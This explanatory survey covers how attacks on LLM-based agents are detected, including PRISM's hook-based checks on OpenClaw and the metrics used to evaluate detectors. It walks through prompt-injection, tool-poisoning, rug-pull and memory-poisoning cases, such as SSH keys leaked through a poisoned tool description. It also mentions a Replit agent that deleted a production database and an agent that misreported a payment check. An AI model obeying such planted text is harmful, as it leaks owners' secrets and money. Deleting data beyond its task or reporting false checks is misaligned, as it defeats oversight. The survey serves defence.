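# Defensive architectures for detecting attacks on LLM-based AI agents

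## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to attack one?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write and run code, work through email and update records. This work requires an agent to read text written by strangers while holding permissions its owner would never give them. An attacker can sometimes make the agent use those permissions on their behalf by planting the right words in a document it reads. Research on the problem has grown quickly. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers from 2023 to October 2025 and counts 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods. Many newer defences are architectures, which place checks at several points in the running agent and use the results to decide whether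 to allow an action, block it or warn someone.

### How an agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or send a message, so it suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In an agent, software called the runtime carries out the steps instead, in a loop.

A run starts when a message arrives. The runtime assembles the context and sends it to the model. The context is all the text the model will see on this turn: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any stored notes that seem relevant. As a freeCodeCamp guide for developers explains, the model then either writes a reply or requests a tool call in a structured format that names the tool and its parameters. If the model requests a tool call, the runtime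 executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, limits each run to 48 hours by default, according to its *Agent loop* documentation.

The model only proposes actions, and nothing happens outside the text until the runtime acts on a proposal. A defence can therefore inspect, change or stop a proposed action before the runtime executes it. OpenClaw lets developers attach their own code through "hooks" that run before a tool call (and can block it), after a tool call, and before a tool's result goes into the stored session record.

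Tools pose quite different risks. Kim and colleagues separate retrieval tools, which bring in outside text by searching the web or reading a file, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Memory can add a delay between text coming in and the agent acting on it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) describes working memory for intermediate steps, short-term memory for recent conversations and long-term memory for lasting knowledge such as the user's preferences. Text that enters long-term memory can return to the context weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from.

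Developers used to write a separate connector for every data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, replaced these with one open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes servers, which expose data and tools, and clients, the AI applications that connect to them. The client requests a server's list of tools, and the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema of expected inputs for each. The model picks a tool based on its description, the client sends the call, and the model reads the result. By 2025 a single marketplace listed more than 16,800 public servers, according to *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system Uber built to detect attacks on its employees' agents. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require that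 a human always be able to deny a tool call, and the protocol prescribes no particular way for users to interact with tools.

Many of the defences that researchers published in 2026 run on OpenClaw, an agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, at first under another name. It runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can reach the file system, the command line and the browser. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that other people write. Wang and colleagues report that OpenClaw has over 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also cite the network company Cisco, which found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills. OpenClaw gives researchers a realistic target with open code. *ClawGuard*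 (2026), a defence against injected instructions, rebuilds two older defences inside OpenClaw for comparison, because their designers had made them mainly for simpler research agents.

### One stream of text

Older software had a version of the same weakness. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years a visitor could type a fragment of SQL into a web form and have the database run it. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate so that the database never interprets it as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token.

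Developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the tags govern what happens inside the model. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on passages that were identical except for their tags. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. The probes identified the model's reasoning as its own with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when everything was tagged as coming from the user, so the style of the text mattered more than its tags. This was a case study on one small model, but the pattern carried over to attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured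 the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where they measured the most.

Models have nonetheless become harder to fool. In the same paper, ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time against all but one model in a test of 100 attacks. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Ye and colleagues suspect that such scores reflect familiarity with known attacks more than an ability to tell where text comes from. An injection they designed to exploit confusion about the source of text succeeded 56–70% of the time against the same models. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that July. Better training therefore makes attacks less likely to succeed, but defenders cannot rely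 on it the way database administrators rely on parameterised queries. Nor can they rely that way on separators and warnings in the prompt, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

These attacks are named for where the instructions enter. In direct prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in the part of the agent's user input that they control. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not interact with the agent directly, but leaves instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will later read. Tool poisoning puts the instructions in a tool's name, description or other metadata. The model has to read a tool's description to choose the tool, so the instructions can do harm before the tool is called. MCP's rules address only part of this problem, because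 the model still receives the description. The rules require client software to treat a tool's annotations, the properties that a server declares about its own tool, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The project's blog (Model Context Protocol (2026)) describes these annotations as hints.

### A ticket, a key and a web request

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a system companies use to track tasks and faults. The agent reads SSH keys, which are private files that let their holder log in to other machines, and then makes a web request. They do not explain why the agent does this, but one possible cause is that an outsider wrote the ticket and hid in it an instruction to collect the keys and send them away.

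| Turn | What entered the context | What the model decided | What took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request for a summary | To fetch the ticket | The runtime retrieved the ticket |
| 2 | The ticket, with the hidden instruction | To read the private keys | The runtime read the key files |
| 3 | The contents of the keys | To make a web request | The keys left the machine |

Each of these actions could be ordinary in another task. An agent that deploys software may need a key, and agents make web requests constantly. The mismatch with the task reveals the attack, since writing a summary doesn't require a private key. A step in one column doesn't always lead to the next. The model may ignore hidden text, or it may propose to read the keys and the runtime may refuse. Only the action in the last row does damage outside the machine, and that damage is hard to undo because the company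 has to replace the keys and find out who used them in the meantime.

A defender can prevent this attack, detect it or respond to it. Prevention makes the attack impossible. If the agent runs under an account that cannot open the key folder, the ticket's wording makes no difference and nobody has to recognise it as an attack. A component that checks every such request against a policy and cannot be bypassed is known in security engineering as a reference monitor. In detection, a detector examines the ticket, the proposed file access or the whole sequence and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, or a score in between. The detector may be a rule, a classifier or another language model. The response layer then acts on the verdict. It might cut the hidden text out of the ticket, ask the user, block the web request or alert the security team.

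A detector has to reach its verdict before turn 3 to stop the theft, because an hour later the company can only start the clean-up. The sensor in Uber's own detection system collected records hourly, so a leaked credential had often already left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber then added a check that scans prompts for secrets before they are sent.

Any of these measures can fail, so security engineers layer them, a principle known as defence in depth. Kim and colleagues organise their survey of agent defences around this principle, and David C likewise recommends combining fixed limits on what the agent may do, techniques that make injection harder, and monitoring for what gets through. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of attacks get past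 both. If both are language models that fail on the same wording, the figure stays close to 20%, and an attacker who knows the design will look for that wording. Adding layers also tends to increase false alarms, since two layers that each stop 5% of harmless actions will together stop between 5% and 10%.

### Measuring a defence

Three measures describe a detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks, recall is the share of attacks that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Li and colleagues tested Uber's ADR system and an older detector, ALRPHFS, on their own benchmark of 42 malicious and 260 benign tasks.

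| | ADR | ALRPHFS |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught (of 42) | 28 | 17 |
| Benign tasks flagged (of 260) | 0 | 34 |
| Precision | 28/28 = 1.00 | 17/51 = 0.33 |
| Recall | 28/42 = 0.67 | 17/42 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 0/260 = 0 | 34/260 = 0.13 |

Some papers merge precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean (0.80 for ADR here).

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real use does. Uber's system handles over 10,000 agent sessions a day. If 10 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, a detector with ALRPHFS's recall and false positive rate would catch about 4 of them and raise some 1,300 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 0.3%. Small tests also leave the false positive rate uncertain. A detector that raises no false alarms in 260 benign tasks could still have a true rate of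 a little over 1%, which could mean more than a hundred false alarms a day at Uber's volume.

Many detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank attacks above benign cases, regardless of the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked attack scores higher than a randomly picked benign case, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign cases score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 catches one attack and flags one benign case. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both attacks and still flags only one benign case. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so a high value is weak evidence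 of how well a detector will work at the threshold its operator uses.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. It can be high even when recall is high, because a detector may raise an alert too late to stop the attack. For example, if an alert about the ticket goes off after the keys have been sent out, the attack has been detected but has still succeeded. *ClawGuard* reports the opposite measure, a defence success rate, which is the share of scenarios in which the attack is prevented. It also counts separately how often the agent refused or the defence blocked the call.

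An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that newer ones have since surpassed. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

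## Where do attacks enter an agent while it runs?

The hidden instruction in the Jira ticket reached the agent in the result of a tool call. An outsider could have delivered the same instruction through a web page, a saved note or an installed skill. These entry points differ in who can write to them, how long their content lasts and what a defender can inspect.

| Entry point | Who may control the content | When the agent reads it | How long it lasts | What a defender can inspect |
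|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | The user, anyone who can write to a connected chat channel, or the author of text the user pastes in | At the start of a turn | The conversation, or longer if the runtime saves it | The sender's identity and the text |
| Fetched pages, files and retrieved documents | Anyone who can publish a page, send an email or add to a document collection | When a tool or search brings it in | The current session, and again at each new retrieval | The source and the full text, including parts a person would not see |
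| Tool descriptions and schemas | Whoever runs the tool server or has broken into it | Whenever the runtime offers the tool, before any call | As long as the server stays connected | The description, and any change since approval |
| Tool results | The server's operator, or anyone whose data the tool returns | After each call | Usually the rest of the session | The raw result and whether it has the expected form |
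| Memory and standing instruction files | Anyone whose content the agent saves, other users of a shared store, plugins with write access, insiders | At the start of a session or when a search selects the entry | Until someone deletes it | Each write, its origin, and each later retrieval |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent's operator, or an attacker who controls or imitates that agent | When agents delegate work or report back | The task, or longer if the receiver saves it | The sender's identity, the message and any permissions passed along |
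| Installed packages and skills | The author, or someone who takes over the author's account | Skill instructions when the skill loads; package code may run without the model reading it | Until someone removes it | Files and signatures before installation, and the program's behaviour afterwards |

### What comes through each channel

User messages don't always come from the agent's owner. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw assigns each incoming chat message to a session by its source and sender, so a defender can check who sent a message before looking at what it says. KimiClaw, a service that Moonshot AI built on OpenClaw, also refuses to forward messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the location of a system's password file, but this kind of filter only catches requests that look dangerous.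 The paper reports 205 test cases run on six OpenClaw-type agents. Requests to explore a network, list its accounts or locate valuable files, which administrators also make for legitimate reasons, succeeded more than 65% of the time on average.

Far more people can plant attacks in the content an agent fetches. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which the attacker emails hidden instructions to someone in the organisation. When that person later asks for a summary of the thread, the agent gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them out using the victim's permissions, without the victim clicking on anything. Document collections have a similar weakness because search ranks documents by relevance, not trustworthiness. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites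 an experiment in which as few as five planted documents in a collection of more than 10,000 corrupted the targeted answers over 90% of the time. Attackers are also using fetched content more often. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all prompts observed by the security company Check Point.

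Some hostile content contains no instructions. Kim and colleagues treat malicious data as a separate attack vector and give the example of a false value for a sensitive financial parameter. A detector that only looks for commands hidden in text would miss this kind of attack.

A legitimate tool can return malicious content, such as a fetched page that contains an attack, or the tool itself can be malicious. In Sotiropoulos's example of a malicious tool, a GitHub tool returns output that suggests follow-up actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) points out that agents keep reusing tool results during a long task, so one bad result can influence many later steps.

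An attacker can exploit messages between agents by impersonating an agent or by taking over a genuine one. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied profile and receives instructions meant for the real one. Cryptographic signatures can expose the impostor, but they don't help when an attacker has taken over a genuine agent, because that agent signs its messages correctly. Chu reports an experiment in which a single manipulated image, fed to one agent, spread from agent to agent until it had compromised more than a million agents.

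Malicious packages can bypass the model. SmarterArticles describes a demonstration in which Becca Lynch of NVIDIA proposed adding a malicious package to a software project's dependencies. The coding agent Cursor installed the package, and the package's code ran automatically. In the model's context this would look like an ordinary installation, so the defender needs to examine the package beforehand or monitor what its code does when it runs.

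### The Invariant Labs demonstration

Tool descriptions became a well-known entry point in April 2025, when the security company Invariant Labs published two experiments on Cursor. *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes the first, in which the researchers connected Cursor to their own server, which offered a tool for adding numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files and pass on their contents. Cursor's agent read the user's SSH key and a settings file that typically holds credentials for other servers, and sent both to the researchers' server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog didn't show the part of the request that contained the key.

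In the second experiment, the researchers connected the agent to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one with another tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained false rules about the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent didn't have to call the adding tool for the attack to work.

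A server can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. An attacker who combines this with false rules about a trusted tool can redirect the agent while its visible log shows only trusted tools. The company recommended that client software show users the full descriptions, restrict data flow between servers, and store a cryptographic fingerprint of each description. The fingerprint reveals later changes, but somebody still has to judge whether the original description was safe. Ten days after making these recommendations, the company released a scanner for both poisoned descriptions and rug pulls, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

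The experiments show that the attack was possible on one popular client. Invariant Labs, which sells agent security tools, did not report how many attempts it made or how often they succeeded, and models have become harder to fool since. Chu cites two studies that give a better idea of how common the problem is. In a preprint covering hundreds of open-source MCP servers, Hou and others found poisoned descriptions in 5% of them. Liu and others later found 47 servers on public registries that stole credentials, ran hostile code or altered results.

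### Entry, mechanism and exit

Both Cursor experiments began with a tool description, but the stolen material left by different routes. It therefore helps to describe an attack by its entry point, the mechanism that does the harm, and its exit route.

| Case | Entry point | Mechanism | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot leak | An email in the user's thread | Hidden instructions replace the task | An outgoing message |
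| Stolen SSH key | The adding tool's description | Hidden instructions make the agent read private files | The call to the adding tool |
| Redirected email | The adding tool's description | Hidden rules change how the agent uses another tool | The trusted email tool |
| Malicious package | A project's list of dependencies | Code runs during installation | A network connection that the code opens |

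A check on the recipients of outgoing email could stop both the Copilot leak and the redirected messages, even if nobody recognised the hidden text. It would miss the SSH key, which was sent out in a request to add two numbers. Filtering incoming email is similarly limited because it doesn't cover tool descriptions. Sotiropoulos lists PDFs, retrieved documents and the output of other agents as other places where the same kind of goal can be hidden.

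SmarterArticles recounts that in June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" that makes it easy to steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft, so a defender who can't control what the agent reads can block its external communication instead.

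An agent can also cause damage without an outward channel. An agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database during a maintenance task it had invented, with no attacker involved. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an agent reports that a supplier payment has passed its checks, and an employee approves a fraudulent transfer. Xu and Chen cite an attack that makes an agent repeat tool calls until it uses six to seven times as many tokens as normal, which raises the victim's computing costs. A list of exits therefore has to include deletions, spending and the agent's reports to people.

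### Attacks that wait

Malicious content can cause harm long after it enters an agent. Chu sorts attacks into four classes by the time between planting and harm. In T1, both happen within a single call to the model. In T2, the planted content persists for some turns but acts before the session ends. In T3, content written to memory in one session causes harm in a later one. T4 covers attacks that are not confined by session boundaries, such as a trigger that lies dormant in the model's trained weights or a slow drift in behaviour that cannot be traced to a single planted item.

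Chu illustrates T3 with an imaginary customer support agent. A customer attaches a PDF to a complaint about a refund. Tiny text in the PDF instructs the agent to remember to approve this customer's larger refunds without verification. The agent saves the rule and replies normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the rule and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Both sessions look routine in the logs, so a detector that examines one session at a time can't connect them.

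A defender has two main chances to catch an attack planted in an agent's memory: when the agent writes the memory and when it retrieves it. When the agent writes it, the runtime still has access to the text's source, such as a customer's PDF. At retrieval, the source is available only if the runtime recorded it, and many agents have by then condensed their notes into summaries, which can obscure both the wording and the source. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) found that a recorded source can also mislead. They planted false records of the agent completing a safety check and labelled them as the agent's own verified work, so the agent skipped the check. Across three kinds of agent and three models, with 50 trials, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against undefended agents. It also got past a defence that compares memories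 and rejects outliers, because the false records agreed with each other.

The same researchers built a defence that examines the structure of each record before saving it. In its best result it cut the attack's success rate to 0%, and it flagged none of 326 benign records. The attacker in these tests could write to memory but hadn't tailored the false records to the defence. The researchers left testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence to future work.

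Researchers have also planted lasting entries in commercial products, including ChatGPT's memory. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text influenced its answers weeks later. Text planted in a standing instruction file can persist in a similar way, and it needs no memory search because the agent loads the file every time. Check Point reports that attackers have begun to plant configuration files that agents trust across sessions. Xu and Chen note that OpenClaw builds its prompt partly from workspace files and can run tasks on a schedule, so a poisoned file could take effect when nobody is watching.

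### Three ways to divide the attack surface

The Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM) is a grid with Chu's time classes on one axis and seven layers of the agent stack on the other. Chu placed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 on the grid. Some papers belong in several cells, so the cell counts add up to 144.

| Stack layer | What it covers | T1: same call | T2: same session | T3: later session | T4: drift or dormant trigger |
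|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Cognitive | Planning and reasoning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | Stored notes and retrieved documents | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool execution | Tool calls and results | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Coordination | Messages between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ecosystem | Tool servers, packages, model files | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance | Logs and accountability | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

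The grid helps a defender decide where to put a detector and how long to keep its telemetry. For example, if a poisoned memory stays dormant for six weeks, the defender needs to check memory writes and keep records for at least six weeks.

Chu also offers a proof that a detector can't detect an attack if it reads data from only one layer and the attack changes data only in another. The detector receives the same input with or without the attack, so its chance of raising an alarm doesn't change. The result follows almost directly from these assumptions, which real attacks often break. For example, once an agent retrieves a poisoned memory, the text is in the context, where a detector that reads the whole context could find it. The proof is a good reason not to expect a check on tool results to find a malicious package, but it doesn't show that every layer needs its own detector for every attack.

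OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, took a different approach in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which drew on more than 100 contributors. The ten risks are:

- goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
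- exploitation of human trust
- rogue agents

Some categories in OWASP's agentic list are entry points, such as memory and the supply chain, but others are mechanisms, such as tool misuse, or outcomes, such as cascading failures. The list works well as a checklist for risk reviews because Sotiropoulos, who co-leads it, pairs each risk with an example and adds mitigations. It is less useful for deciding where to put a check, because prompt injection alone maps to six of the ten categories, by SmarterArticles' count. Chu similarly objects that OWASP's older list for language model applications gives one label to poisoned documents, jailbreaks that spread between agents, and character strings optimised to defeat a model's training, although they need different defences. The agentic list partly addresses this by giving memory, the supply chain and communication between agents their own entries.

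Kim and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the agent. External attackers can only alter things the agent may read, such as web pages and tool descriptions. User-level attackers can supply some or all of the agent's input, and internal attackers can reach components such as the memory or the model itself. This classification helps defenders decide which attackers to plan for. The survey also rates agents on seven design dimensions, each running from rigid to flexible. Memory, for example, ranges from none, to notes that last one session, to notes that persist across sessions. A designer who doesn't need persistent memory can leave it out, so that an attacker has no stored notes to poison.

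The schemes disagree most about memory. Kim and colleagues assign memory poisoning to internal attackers, whom they consider the most dangerous but least practical. In Chu's refund example, however, the attacker is an ordinary customer with a PDF. Chu also cites an attack called MINJA, which planted false memories through queries alone and succeeded in 98.2% of attempts. The schemes differ partly because Kim and colleagues define memory poisoning as direct manipulation of the memory store and could class the PDF as indirect prompt injection. A defender who relied on their ranking might still give memory too little attention.

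Papers also disagree about where indirect prompt injection belongs. Chu puts it in the tool execution layer because the hostile text comes back from a tool. Xu and Chen put it in a layer for context and instructions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) classifies prompt injection under perception. These choices affect which areas appear neglected.

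### The least defended areas

Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% concerned perception. Only four (4.7%) concerned actions such as tool misuse, code injection and escapes from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). But in Chu's grid, tool execution is the second most studied layer, with 27 of the 144 entries. Much of the difference probably comes from where each survey counts indirect prompt injection. Based on both surveys, researchers seem to have studied how hostile text reaches a tool-using agent far more than how to contain the code the agent then runs.

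The surveys agree more closely about the ecosystem. Chu's grid has 12 entries for it, but only one covers attacks that take effect in a later session or after a longer delay. Of the 19 studies that Xu and Chen chose as representative, 13 deal with context and tools, two with stored state and two with the ecosystem. Only two of the 19 propose a full defence. Hossain and colleagues likewise found 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper.

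Chu found no published defence for seven of the grid's 28 cells. Three of these concern attacks on the trained model that last beyond a single call. The other four concern dormant or drifting attacks on tools, coordination and the ecosystem, and ecosystem attacks that carry over between sessions. Chu counts documented attacks in three of the seven cells, which is too few, because the survey also describes backdoors hidden in trained models. One person assigned all the papers and some of the totals conflict, so the individual counts are rough. The lack of tests is clearer, since none of the ten security benchmarks Chu examined covers T3 or T4 attacks. Defenders therefore can't use them to check a product's claim to protect against slow attacks.

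These figures count publications, so they may understate how well an operator is protected. Chu's search left out most vendor advisories and conference talks, and the survey isn't meant to list the defences companies already use. For example, a company that installs only signed and reviewed packages has some protection at the ecosystem layer, even if no paper covers its agents.

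## How does an architecture place checks along an agent's run?

A defender who wants to cover several entry points has to run checks at several moments in the agent's loop. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Frank Li, 2026) describes a defence that runs checks at ten such moments. PRISM connects through OpenClaw's hooks, so operators don't have to edit OpenClaw's own code to install it, or patch that code again after every update.

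Li built PRISM using only existing methods of recognising attacks, in about 4,600 lines of code, and concentrated on where the checks sit and how they share results. A plugin inside the OpenClaw process contains all ten hooks. Four optional programs run beside it on the same machine: a scanner that assesses suspicious text, a proxy that compares tool calls with a policy, a monitor that watches important files for changes, and a dashboard where the operator reads the log and edits the policy.

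Li designed PRISM to defend against attackers who send the agent messages, plant text for it to read, get data out of it or alter its local control files. PRISM does not cover poisoned models, machines the attacker already controls or most supply-chain attacks. Stopping the malicious package that Cursor installed would therefore require another defence.

### Ten hooks in five phases

| Phase | Hook | What OpenClaw lets a plugin do | How PRISM uses it |
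|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | `message_received` | Observe | Scores the incoming message |
| Arrival | `before_prompt_build` | Change the prompt | Scores the prompt and adds a warning if risk is high |
| Before a tool runs | `before_tool_call` | Change or block the call, or ask for approval | Checks the tool, command, file path and destination |
| After a tool runs | `after_tool_call` | Observe | Scans the result and raises the risk score |
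| After a tool runs | `tool_result_persist` | Rewrite the stored result | Removes suspicious text |
| Outgoing messages | `before_message_write` | Rewrite or block the stored message | Catches suspicious text that earlier hooks missed |
| Outgoing messages | `message_sending` | Rewrite or cancel the message | Looks for secrets and blocks messages in risky conversations |
| Session upkeep | Sub-agent creation | Observe only, since August 2026 | Blocks new sub-agents if risk is very high |
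| Session upkeep | `session_end` | Observe | Clears the session's score |
| Session upkeep | `gateway_start` | Observe | Restores saved scores |

The third column follows OpenClaw's *Hook reference*, which describes the software in autumn 2026, about half a year after Li's paper.

In the Jira example, PRISM first scores the user's request for a summary, finds nothing suspicious and lets it pass. No check on user messages could detect the attack, because the hidden instruction is still in Jira.

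The model then proposes to fetch the ticket, and `before_tool_call` gives PRISM its first chance to stop an action. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, the plugin receives the tool's name, its parameters and, if OpenClaw has it, the requester's identity. PRISM can reject dangerous forms of command, programs that aren't on an approved list, protected file paths and private network addresses. Fetching a ticket from a permitted site breaks none of these rules, so the call goes ahead.

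The hidden instruction enters with the tool result, which PRISM can check in two hooks. In `after_tool_call`, it can scan the ticket thoroughly with the help of a language model, but OpenClaw ignores anything this hook returns, so the scan can only raise the session's risk score, which later hooks consult. In `tool_result_persist`, PRISM can replace suspicious passages before OpenClaw stores the result for reuse. But OpenClaw doesn't let this hook wait for an answer from another program, so the redaction has to rely on fast local rules.

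If the score is high enough the next time OpenClaw builds a prompt, PRISM adds a notice not to obey instructions in fetched content. If the model still proposes to read the private keys, `before_tool_call` runs again, and a rule that protects the key folder blocks the call even if no detector caught the instruction. Without such a rule, a high score may still stop the theft, because PRISM withholds high-risk tools from risky sessions.

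If these checks fail and the agent reads the keys, the rules on destinations have to stop any web request that would send them out, because that request is also a tool call. Li describes the filter for secrets as a check on outgoing messages, so it would catch a key pasted into a chat reply. The outgoing phase therefore does not check everything that leaves the machine.

The last three hooks manage the defence itself. One stops a risky session from creating sub-agents, helper agents that take over part of a task. The other two clear a session's score when it ends and, if the operator has enabled this, restore saved scores after a restart.

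The hooks also differ in what happens when the plugin crashes or takes too long. If a handler for `before_tool_call` fails, OpenClaw blocks the tool call, but if a handler for `message_sending` fails, OpenClaw logs the error, skips the handler and can still send the message. A fault in PRISM would therefore stop the agent from using tools, but it could also let messages go out without being checked for secrets.

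### Rules first, then a model

PRISM scans text at several hooks, so most of its scanning has to be quick. The first stage undoes simple disguises by converting equivalent characters to a standard form, decoding some encoded characters and removing invisible ones. It then applies weighted rules that add points to a suspicion score for patterns such as phrases that override the model's instructions, requests for the system prompt, or language about sending credentials.

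The second stage checks the results of certain tools, and only when the first stage finds them suspicious. The plugin sends the text to the scanner, which applies the rules again. If the score is very high, the scanner immediately returns malicious. Otherwise it can query a language model on the same machine, combine the answer with the score, and return benign, suspicious or malicious. If the model fails or times out, the scanner falls back on the rules.

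Text therefore reaches the model only if it triggers enough rules, but not a great many. Li used 30 text samples to measure the errors made when text skips the model because it triggers many rules. The reported rates imply that 16 samples were attacks and 14 were benign. The rules alone caught 10 of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of the benign samples, some of which quoted attacks or deliberately used security vocabulary.

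Li then supplied the scanner with prewritten model verdicts for the samples designed to test this stage. The scanner caught all 16 attacks and flagged only four benign samples. All four had scored so high on the rules that the scanner never consulted the model. Raising the threshold would let the model correct such mistakes, but more cases would then have to wait for its verdict. Because the verdicts were prewritten, the test shows how much a good model could add, but not how good any real model is.

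### A risk score that expires

PRISM adds up warning signs over time, because one suspicious phrase in a ticket may be harmless but several in a row are more worrying. Each sign eventually expires, so one odd document doesn't restrict the agent forever.

PRISM's responses become stricter as the score rises. Suppose it adds a warning to the prompt at 10 points, blocks high-risk tools at 20 and blocks new sub-agents at 30 (these numbers are invented). A ticket with a doubtful passage adds 12 points, so PRISM warns the model. If a second such ticket arrives before the first one's points expire, the score reaches 24 and the agent loses its high-risk tools. If it arrives later, the score is only 12 and the agent keeps those tools. Li acknowledges that the protection depends on how long signs of an attack count toward the score and how an attacker spaces them. A longer expiry time catches slower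 attacks but prolongs the effect of false alarms.

PRISM keeps separate risk scores for conversations and sessions. Suspicious messages raise the conversation's score, which can block outgoing messages. Suspicious prompts and tool results raise the session's score, which governs tools and sub-agents. Li separated the scores so that risk from one session would not count against unrelated sessions sharing the same chat channel. The separation works only if OpenClaw labels each session correctly.

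If the plugin can't reach the scanner, PRISM adds a limited number of points instead of blocking the agent outright. This keeps the agent running during a fault, but harmless text also receives the extra points. In Li's tests without a working scanner, the plugin blocked some benign training examples because these points pushed them over a threshold.

PRISM records its decisions in a log designed to reveal tampering. A hash, which is a short fingerprint of an entry's contents, links each entry to the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the chain. An intruder could recalculate ordinary hashes, so PRISM also uses an HMAC, a fingerprint that can't be computed without a secret key. On an artificial log of 200 entries, 95% of full checks took less than 9 milliseconds. An investigator can use the log to detect that someone altered an entry,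 but the log can't prevent the alteration or recover what the entry contained.

### Eighty test cases

Li's main test has 80 cases written by hand, of which 44 are attacks and 36 are benign. Forty-seven of the cases are sequences of events that pass through the plugin's hooks. Another 18 are tool abuse, such as a caller using somebody else's session or a tool that the policy forbids, and the other 15 are permitted uses of tools. Li ran all 80 through five configurations, using the small open model Qwen3 8B in the scanner.

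| Configuration | Attacks blocked (of 44) | Benign cases flagged (of 36) | 95th-percentile time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PRISM | 0 | 0 | 0.007 ms |
| Text rules only | 18 (40.9%) | 8 (22.2%) | 0.046 ms |
| Plugin | 20 (45.5%) | 7 (19.4%) | 0.583 ms |
| Plugin and scanner | 24 (54.5%) | 5 (13.9%) | 12.5 s |
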